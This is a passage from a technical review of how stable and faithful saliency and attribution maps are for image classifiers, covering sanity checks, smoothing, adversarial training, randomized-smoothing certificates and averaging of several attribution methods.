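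A more basic objection concerns the choice of inputs. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that two images that look alike to us may not be alike to the model. In their example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept the right label. A stability test that discards the mislabelled copies would rely on the few that remain, many of which may have nearly been mislabelled too.

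They therefore count an input $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if the model's score for the predicted class $y$ is similar as well:

$$|f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho.$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such inputs. A lower value means a more robust method.

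To find similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image. Its generator turns random numbers into images, and another part is trained to distinguish these from "real" images, which are about 1,500 copies of the original. Further terms in the training objective keep the label the same and control how much the class score changes. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

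Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure on well-trained networks and on poorly trained ones that had made only one or two passes over the training data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 84% and 57%. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks on all three datasets, while maximum sensitivity did not. Under maximum sensitivity, integrated gradients was the least robust method on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most robust on the poorly trained one, and Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last on chest X-rays.

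They take the constant order as a sign that their measure isolates the attribution method from the quality of the model, but that doesn't follow. In the noise tests in the previous section, which method was most stable depended on the network, so a good measure may well rank the methods differently for different networks. The new measure also uses raw distances, so the order may stay constant partly because some methods simply produce larger scores.

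The experiments don't enforce similar outputs very strictly either. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large $\delta$, and their example images use $\delta = 5$. If the other class scores stay the same, changing the predicted class's score by 5 multiplies or divides its odds by about 148. As printed, the term that controls the class score is zero only once the score has dropped by at least $\delta$, so it pushes the outputs apart instead of keeping them close.

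Even a strict version would not settle whether the map or the model is at fault, because a model can reach equal outputs in different ways. In the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the output is 1.00 at both inputs, so the pair counts as similar however small $\delta$ is. The gradient would get a poor score for the pair, although it is correct at both points.

### Stability relative to the model's behaviour

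Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, look inside the model for this reason. They trained a small network to separate two classes and slightly perturbed its inputs. Some of the perturbed inputs kept their label, but the activations they produced in the hidden layer resembled those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change in such a case, and they propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model:

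$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max(\Delta, \epsilon_{\min})}.$$

The division in the numerator is feature by feature, so it measures relative change and doesn't penalize methods with large attribution scores. The term $\Delta$ can be the relative change in the input, the relative change in the internal representation (the activations of a hidden layer), or the plain change in the output scores. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Higher values of the measure mean less stability.

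The three versions can give very different results for the same pair of inputs. The network $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ computes the maximum of its inputs from two hidden values, $x_2$ and $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. As the input moves from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1.00)$, the hidden values go from $(0.99, 0.01)$ to $(1.00, 0)$. The Shapley values barely change, and the ratios for this pair are:

| Relative to | Change in Shapley values | Change in the model or input | Ratio |
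|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.028 | 0.014 | 2.0 |
| Internal representation | 0.028 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Output | 0.028 | 0 | $0.028/\epsilon_{\min}$ |

The explanation looks very stable relative to the internal representation, because one hidden value has dropped to zero. The output hasn't changed at all, so the explanation's stability relative to the output depends entirely on the choice of $\epsilon_{\min}$. We can't calculate any of the ratios for the gradient map $(1, 0)$, because the formula divides by a score of zero.

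Comparing the versions is still informative. If an explanation changes a lot relative to the input but little relative to the internal representation, the model probably caused much of the change. If it also changes a lot relative to the internal representation, the attribution method is the more likely cause.

Agarwal and colleagues compared six attribution methods and a control with random scores on records about credit, bail and income. They used 100 records from each dataset and 50 perturbations of each record. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad did best when stability was measured relative to changes in the model's internal representation and output.

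*Rethinking Robustness* also ranks SmoothGrad second for robustness but last for faithfulness among the methods tested. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but more faithful.

Researchers still debate how to define stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites one definition that counts only variations in unimportant features. The definition is appealing but circular, because we would need a correct explanation to know which features are unimportant.

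### Guided Backpropagation and the sanity checks

A map can be stable without explaining the model. A map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable, but it is clearly not an explanation. An edge detector's output is easier to mistake for one, because it depends on the image, changes little under slight noise and often outlines the object that the model recognized. But an edge detector only marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the model.

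*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced tests of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. The main test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random. So did the Guided Grad-CAM map, which is the Guided Backpropagation map multiplied by the Grad-CAM map.

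In another test, they trained a network on digit images with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the map used absolute or signed values. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. With signed values, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients roughly multiplies the image by a gradient, so the shape of the image can survive even when the gradient is random.

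Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the behaviour of Guided Backpropagation mathematically. They start with a network with random weights that compares small patches $y_j$ of the image with filters $w_i$, applies a ReLU and adds up the results with weights $V_{ij}$. Up to scaling, the map for a class is

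$$\phi(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^\top \sum_i \max(0, V_{ij})\; \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0]\; w_i,$$

where $D_j^\top$ puts patch $j$ back in its place in the image. The condition $w_i^\top y_j > 0$ keeps only filters that point in roughly the same direction as the patch, and the average of many such random filters points in exactly that direction. Guided Backpropagation also removes the negative $V_{ij}$, so the remaining contributions add up and the map approximately reproduces the image, whatever the class. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative weights cancel out and leave noise.

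In a trained network, the reconstruction is only partial, because the early layers filter out patches without edges. But when Nie and colleagues calculated maps for different classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, each image's Guided Backpropagation maps differed far less than its gradient maps. They also perturbed a photograph of a panda so that a trained VGG-16 network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, while the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

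Guided Backpropagation has a low average sensitivity because its map is a partial copy of the image. A small change to the image therefore changes the map only a little, even if the prediction changes completely.

### Challenges to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the result of a sanity check may depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both give maps that highlight it, even if the attribution method works perfectly. They designed tasks in which the right map is known and differs from the map a random network would produce. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

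This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The result is consistent with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, because training can change which patches pass through the early layers while the map still hardly depends on the class. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both Guided Backpropagation and the gradient pass the check, it may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

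Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the check compares maps. A method scores well when its maps before and after randomization have low structural similarity, and they prove that expected similarity is lowest for uncorrelated maps. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their high scores.

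They also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to part of an image, such as the smooth surface of a lake, that part can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so it should get a low score before and after randomization. Randomizing a layer can even leave the class scores largely intact in networks with skip connections, which copy signals past that layer.

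When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies to test faithfulness, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is the opposite of what the randomization check would lead us to expect. But blurring removes edges, so the test may favour any map that highlights edges. Adding an edge detector to the comparison would show how large this advantage is.

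The main result of the sanity checks has held up better than their use for ranking methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the maps from every method that leaves the gradient unmodified change when the model's weights are randomized. A method that fails the check on a well-chosen task has a serious problem, but a larger change in the map doesn't mean a better explanation.

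### Reading the tests together

Each kind of test has a useless map that passes it:

| Map | Stable under small input changes | Changes when the weights become random | Matches the effect of removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed picture for all images and models | Yes | No | No |
| Edge detector | Mostly | No | Partly |
| New random noise each time | No | Yes | No |
| One random picture per model | Yes | Yes | No |

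Stability and randomization tests together rule out the first three, but a picture drawn at random once for each model would pass both and fail only a faithfulness test. Faithfulness alone isn't enough when users want an explanation that also holds for similar inputs.

Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* tests whether the prediction and the map respond to the same parts of an image. The test hides random regions of an image 5,000 times and ranks the regions by their effect on the prediction and by their effect on the map. The correlation between the two rankings averaged above 0.6 on MNIST for every method except Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.35 for DeepLIFT, the best method, but 0.05 for Grad-CAM and about zero for layer-wise relevance propagation. Grad-CAM scored poorly here although it had been the most stable method in the large noise test on ImageNet. It did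 comparatively well when Tan tested a transformer on ImageNet, so the result depends on the network. Tan acknowledges that hiding regions produces unnatural images, on which a network may behave oddly.

A few comparisons can narrow down why a particular map is unstable. If two runs on the same image give different maps, the attribution method is at fault. If the runs agree but a small perturbation changes both the map and the hidden-layer activations, the model is probably responsible for much of the change. If allowing for a shift of a few pixels raises the overlap well above the level for unrelated maps, the ordinary overlap score has overstated the instability.

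## Smoothing, retraining and certification of single methods

Developers can smooth a single attribution method's maps, train the network so that the maps are steadier, or calculate a guarantee that parts of a map will stay the same when the input changes slightly. Combining several methods is worth the extra computation only if the result is better than that of a single method treated in these ways.

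### Smoothing the explanation

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to make saliency maps clearer. Dombrowski and colleagues tested it as a defence against attacks, along with an alternative that needs less computation. In the alternative, the ReLU network still makes the predictions, but a copy with softplus units in place of the ReLUs produces the map. The curvature theorem in their paper implies that a small softplus parameter $\beta$ limits how fast the copy's gradient can change direction. Values around 1 worked well.

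The two defences are closely related. For a single unit with weights $w$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over infinitely many noisy copies gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit, if the noise follows a certain bell-shaped distribution. This distribution is close to a normal one with standard deviation $\sigma$, where

$$\beta \approx \frac{1.7}{\sigma\,\|w\|}.$$

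More noise therefore corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. In the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, noise of 0.1 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 12, and both give $x_1$ a score of 0.53 at the first input. No such proof exists for deeper networks, but the two kinds of map look similar.

Dombrowski and colleagues first tried smoothing on images that an attacker had designed for the unsmoothed maps. As they lowered $\beta$, the original map reappeared for all six attribution methods. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

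An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, so they also ran 100 attacks of this kind on the gradient map and layer-wise relevance propagation. The resulting maps resembled the attacker's target much less than without smoothing, although the perturbations were at least as visible. Both defences worked about equally well. But the resulting maps were compared with the target and not with the original map, so the results show that smoothing makes it hard to impose a chosen map, but not that it keeps the map from changing.

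Softplus smoothing takes much less computation than SmoothGrad because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, like an ordinary gradient map. SmoothGrad needs both passes for every noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50 copies. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) tested attacks on CIFAR-10 images and found that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients was more robust than the usual version.

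### The smoothed network and the network in use

One objection to smoothing is that a smoothed map explains a different network from the one that made the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. When they put softplus units into a trained ResNet-50, its gradient maps became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, so the maps described a network that did no better than chance. A transformer's accuracy fell less, from 67% to 59%.

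Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps looked more like Guided Backpropagation maps as $\beta$ decreased. Since Guided Backpropagation partly copies the image, some of the added stability may come from the image rather than from what the network learned. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues call the distortion from this kind of smoothing an explanation gap and propose a way to measure it in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025). They include Grad-CAM among the methods that gain smoothness but lose faithfulness.

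*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that we should demand robust attribution scores only where the model is robust.

However, smoothing can also make a map more faithful to the effect of larger changes, such as removing a feature. Yeh and colleagues prove that under certain conditions smoothing lowers infidelity as well as sensitivity. The example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.00, 0.99)$ illustrates why:

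| Features set to zero | Actual drop in output | Drop implied by the gradient | Drop implied by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average squared error is 0.33 for the gradient and 0.16 for SmoothGrad. For a tiny change, however, the gradient is more accurate. If $x_1$ rises by 0.001, the output also rises by 0.001, as the gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts about half as much. So whether smoothing distorts the explanation depends on the size of the changes the user wants to know about.

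Experiments on real images also give mixed results. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested a smoothing method called MeTFA on several attribution methods, including RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each pixel by how high the class score is when that pixel stays visible. Smoothing made RISE slightly less faithful by the usual measures but considerably more faithful by measures that add noise to the image. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) concludes that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task, and proposes optimizing explanations directly for the chosen balance.

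Developers can avoid the objection by using softplus from the start of training, so that the smooth network also makes the predictions. In the ResNet-50 experiment, this gave much more stable maps than ReLU, with nearly the same accuracy, 75%.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each image instead:

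$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. For each group of training images, the program first searches, often in dozens of small steps, for perturbations that increase the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The search makes training slower.

Adversarial training makes predictions more stable but does not directly control the maps. If the output barely changes near an image, the gradient there must be small on average, but its direction can still change. Levine and colleagues found that adversarial training barely helped the maps of a small MNIST network. When they attacked the gradient map, the top quarter of pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it, compared with 25% by chance.

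They had more success when they trained on the maps themselves. They searched for the perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ whose gradient map $g(\tilde{x})$ differed most from the original, and added the difference to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2.$$

The overlap under the same attack rose to over 80%, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

Other studies report better results for ordinary adversarial training. Bansal and colleagues found that it made gradient maps far more stable under heavy noise, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it also helped against attacks in their ImageNette experiments. The benefit seems to depend on the network, the data and the attack.

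Adversarial training can make a network much less accurate. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional networks. On ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76% to 56% and that of DenseNet-161 from 77% to 66%. Gradient-based maps located the main object better after this training, but maps from Grad-CAM and from methods that hide parts of the image did not improve significantly.

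Two common faithfulness tests, deletion and insertion, gave opposite results in this comparison. Deletion removes the highest-scored pixels first and favours maps for which the class probability stays low. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in the same order and favours maps for which the probability is high. Adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and ordinary ones on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to confidence, which averaged 0.56 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the ordinary one. A less confident network has lower probabilities throughout, which improves its deletion score and worsens its insertion score, whatever its maps look like.

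### Adding a blur inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. An added block takes the pattern grids $A$ that come out of the network's first block of layers, blurs each grid slightly, mixes the blurred grids with learned weights and adds the result to the originals:

$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\text{blur}(A)\big).$$

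The blur is part of the network during both training and use, so the map explains the network that makes the predictions. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks with and without it on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The table gives the ImageNette results, with scores for the gradient map:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
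| Accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Change in map relative to output (lower is more stable) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Sparsity is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a single pixel has the entire score. The gain in sparsity was small on ImageNette but large on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training raised the index from 0.54 to 0.74. The maps also changed less under Gaussian noise after adversarial training, and even less with the blur.

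The last row uses the measure from Agarwal and colleagues that divides the relative change in the map by the change in the output scores. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three datasets. The blur reversed about four fifths of this loss of stability on ImageNette and two thirds on Fashion-MNIST, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

This deterioration doesn't necessarily mean the maps changed more. The measure divides by the change in the outputs, which adversarial training makes smaller. It also divides the change in each pixel's score by the score itself, so a sparse map with many scores near zero can look unstable. The better results under noise suggest that the maps became steadier, but less so than the outputs.

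Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps. For each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the students saw a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network it came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it was sufficient to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

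| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the maps from the retrained networks, and many described those from the ordinary networks as too noisy. But the study only collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone could predict the network's behaviour or notice its mistakes. The higher trust is not entirely reassuring either, because the retrained networks were right on about 80% of test images in both datasets, compared with about 90% for the ordinary ones.

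### Curvature penalties and larger learning rates

Another approach is to penalize curvature during training. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested a version that adds the squared length of a gradient to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \log p_y(x)\|^2,$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label. This also limits curvature because, for a confident network, the second derivatives of the log-probability are roughly products of first derivatives. To adjust the weights, however, the program has to differentiate the gradient again, which made training about four times slower.

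They found that simply raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, worked about as well. If the loss near a minimum is $\frac{1}{2}a\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to $(1 - \eta a)\theta$, which is closer to the minimum only if $\eta a < 2$. With a large $\eta$, training can't settle where the curvature $a$ is high, so it ends up in a flatter region.

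This is curvature with respect to the weights, while the stability of a map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. The two are related because each layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so the effects of changing either depend on the same signal from later layers. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a higher learning rate lowers the expected input curvature, but only under several assumptions, one of which they checked only on a small MNIST network.

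The main experiment attacked the gradient maps of networks trained on ImageNette. Sensitivity here is the largest distance the attack achieved between two maps of length 1, minus a small penalty for changing the network's output, so it can be at most 2.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
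| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The larger learning rate gave almost the same accuracy as the explicit penalty, and similar stability, without the extra computation. The transformer became unstable when all its layers used the high rate, so its final classification layer needed a rate ten times lower than the rest.

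The gain over normal practice may be smaller than in the table, because the baseline used a deliberately cautious learning rate. Its accuracy of 77% is low for ImageNette, where the smaller ResNet-18 of Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3% with ordinary training. Developers who use a high learning rate may already have much of the benefit. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch on small datasets, so it is unclear whether the result holds for large pretrained models. The result often fails to hold for softmax attention maps, which can become less stable at high learning rates.

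### How randomized smoothing gives a guarantee

If a map withstands every attack that researchers try, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change some property of the map. The usual technique, randomized smoothing, treats the network and the attribution method as a black box. Anani and colleagues apply it to single pixels in four steps:

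1. Simplify the map by giving the highest-scored $K$ percent of pixels the value 1 and the rest 0.
2. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and compute the simplified map. Repeat this for many noisy copies.
3. Count how often each pixel gets a 1, and use the count to test whether the true probability of a 1, or of a 0, is above a threshold $\tau$.
4. If it is, certify the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

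The guarantee follows from how much the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. Suppose a pixel gets a 1 with probability $p$ for noisy copies of $x$. For copies of $x + \delta$, the probability is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. In the worst case, all the copies that give the pixel a 0 lie on the side towards which the perturbation moves the image. Even then, the probability stays above one half as long as the perturbation is shorter than

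$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius $R$ is 0.10. A perturbation of this length can reduce a probability of 75% to 50% but no further, so the pixel keeps the same value in most noisy copies. Anani and colleagues slightly overstate the guarantee by implying that the pixel would also remain certified. Its probability can fall below $\tau$, and certifying the perturbed image would then leave the pixel undecided.

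### Certificates for overlap and for pixels

Levine and colleagues introduced the first certificate of this kind in 2019, for top-k overlap. They sort the scores of a smoothed map, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that $h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest. At least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels are sure to stay there under any perturbation of length up to $\rho$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge h_{[2k-i]}.$$

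The 2 is there because one score may fall while the other rises. If fewer than $i$ of the top pixels stayed, more than $k - i$ others would have replaced the ones that dropped out. At least one of these replacements would have started below rank $2k - i$ and would have to overtake a pixel from the top $i$, which the condition rules out.

Ordinary SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies gave useless guarantees, because the statistical error was so large that two scores had to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies and, before averaging, set the highest gradients in each copy to 1 and the rest to 0. This gave meaningful guarantees on ImageNet for perturbations of length 0.03.

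Unlike an overlap certificate, the 2025 certificate from Anani and colleagues identifies which pixels will stay. They tested it on 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks, using 100 images, 100 noisy copies of each and radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22.

These radii are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about 0.07 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. In an ordinary image file, which stores only whole levels, a perturbation of that length could change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one level each. An attack that changes every value by two levels is about 30 times as long as this radius.

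On ResNet-18, almost no pixels were certified for integrated gradients, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation or the gradient map, even at the smallest radius. RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. All methods did better when applied to the network's coarse last layer instead of the pixels, and larger radii generally lowered the certified share. Grad-CAM and its relatives did worse on the transformer than on convolutional networks, while RISE did well on both.

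With a threshold of $\tau = 0.95$, no method had any certified pixels, partly because 100 copies are too few. Even if a pixel gets a 1 in all of them, we can conclude with the required 99.9% confidence only that its probability of getting a 1 is above about 93%. More copies would help but take longer. RISE runs the network on 6,000 partly hidden versions of the image to make one map, so a certified map based on 100 copies already needs 600,000 runs.

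### Certified maps that explain little

A certificate applies to the majority result over noisy copies of an image, and this result may differ from the map of the original. It also doesn't show that either map is faithful, since a method that produces the same map for every image would get a perfect certificate.

Anani and colleagues found nearly such a case. When they applied the gradient and Guided Backpropagation to the last layer of ResNet-18, both had a very high share of certified pixels, but the maps were almost constant grid patterns that came from the network's design. To test whether certified pixels were in the right place, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and checked whether the pixels certified as important for one class fell on that class's photograph. These two methods did no better than chance. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation did well.

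A faithfulness test didn't detect the problem. When Anani and colleagues removed the certified pixels of the grid patterns, the network's confidence fell steeply, as it would for a good explanation. They suggest that removing pixels in a grid disrupts the image so much that the network fails, whether or not those pixels mattered to the original prediction.

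## Combining methods: what the mathematics guarantees

The simplest way to combine several attribution methods is to scale their maps to the same total and average them pixel by pixel. Rieger and Hansen (2019) proposed this in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* and supported it with a short proof. They took the idea from prediction, where the average of several models often has smaller errors than the individual models.

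### The error of an average

Suppose a prediction has a true explanation $\phi^*$, and $k$ methods produce the maps $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ with mean $\bar\phi$. The error of method $j$ splits into two parts:

$$\phi^j - \phi^* = (\phi^j - \bar\phi) + (\bar\phi - \phi^*).$$

Taking the squared length of both sides and averaging over the methods gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j\|\phi^j - \phi^*\|^2 = \|\bar\phi - \phi^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_j\|\phi^j - \bar\phi\|^2 + 2(\bar\phi - \phi^*)^\top\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_j(\phi^j - \bar\phi).$$

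The last term is zero because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The average squared error of the methods therefore equals the squared error of their mean map plus the spread of the individual maps around it. Since the spread is never negative, the mean map's squared error is never larger than the methods' average, and it is strictly smaller unless all the maps are identical.

The mean can still have a larger error than the best method. If one method returns the true explanation, $(1, 0)$, and another returns $(0, 1)$, their squared errors are 0 and 2, which average 1. The mean of the two explanations is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5. This is better than the average result of picking a method at random, but worse than the result of picking the correct one. If the errors of two methods are uncorrelated, the squared error of the mean is a quarter of the sum of their squared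 errors, so the mean beats the better method only if the other method's squared error is less than three times as large.

Averaging also doesn't cancel errors that all the methods share. This is a concern because many attribution methods start from the same gradient. For ImageNet, Rieger and Hansen averaged the gradient map, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Two of these, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients, can highlight the image's own structure whatever the network has learned. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the aggregate, and recommend combining a diverse set.

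The proof also doesn't assume that $\phi^*$ is the true explanation. The identity holds for any map in its place, including an unrelated image, and the mean is closer to that map than the typical method is. So the proof can't show that the methods estimate a true explanation, or that one exists.

Rieger and Hansen also proposed a variant that lowers the scores of pixels on which the methods disagree:

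$$\phi_i^{\text{var}} = \frac{\bar\phi_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores for pixel $i$, and the constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero. The paper sets $\epsilon$ to ten times the average $\sigma$ in the dataset, which makes the variant almost the same as the plain mean. Compared with a pixel on which all methods agree, a pixel with average disagreement loses 9% of its score, and one with three times the average loses 23%. The proof covers only the plain mean, and the paper's attack tests also leave out the variant, because a formula with the scores in both the numerator and the denominator is harder to optimize.

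### From errors to stability

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, present the same average and the same proof as a defence against attacks. However, the proof concerns the error of a map at one input, while robustness concerns how much the map changes between two inputs. To apply the argument to robustness, we have to replace errors with changes. Let $c_j = \phi^j(x + \delta) - \phi^j(x)$ be the change in the map of method $j$, and $\bar c$ the change in the average map. Then

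$$\|\bar c\|^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j\|c_j\|^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j\|c_j - \bar c\|^2.$$

This version doesn't need a true explanation, because the ideal change is zero. A similar guarantee holds for the worst case. An attacker who targets the average can change it by at most the mean of the largest changes possible for each method. To reach this limit, a single perturbation would have to change every map by its maximum amount in the same direction.

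The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how little the guarantee can be worth. When the input moves from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1.00)$, the gradient map flips and the Shapley values barely move:

| Explanation | Change in the scores | Squared change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 1) | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Shapley values | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Plain average of the two | (−0.505, 0.505) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

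The average's squared change is below 1.00, the mean for the two methods, as the identity implies. But it is about 2,550 times that of the Shapley values alone. The improvement over the mean also disappears when the changes are not squared. In ordinary distance, the mean change for the two methods is $(1.41 + 0.014)/2 = 0.71$, exactly the same as for the average, because both maps change in the same direction and averaging cancels none of the change.

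Averaging works better when the methods are about equally stable and their changes are not closely related. Suppose a random perturbation changes a pixel's score with variance $s^2$ under each of $k$ methods, and the changes of any two methods have correlation $r$. The sum of the $k$ changes has variance $ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average,

$$s^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}.$$

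The table shows what percentage of the variance remains:

| Number of methods | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 90% |

With five methods and a correlation of 0.5, 60% of the variance remains, so the typical distance shrinks by about 23%. Doubling the number of methods to ten only lowers the remaining variance to 55%. Including a method that is less stable than the others can make the combination less stable. When two methods are weighted optimally, the less stable one helps only if their correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. A method with twice the standard deviation of the other therefore helps only if the correlation is below 0.5.

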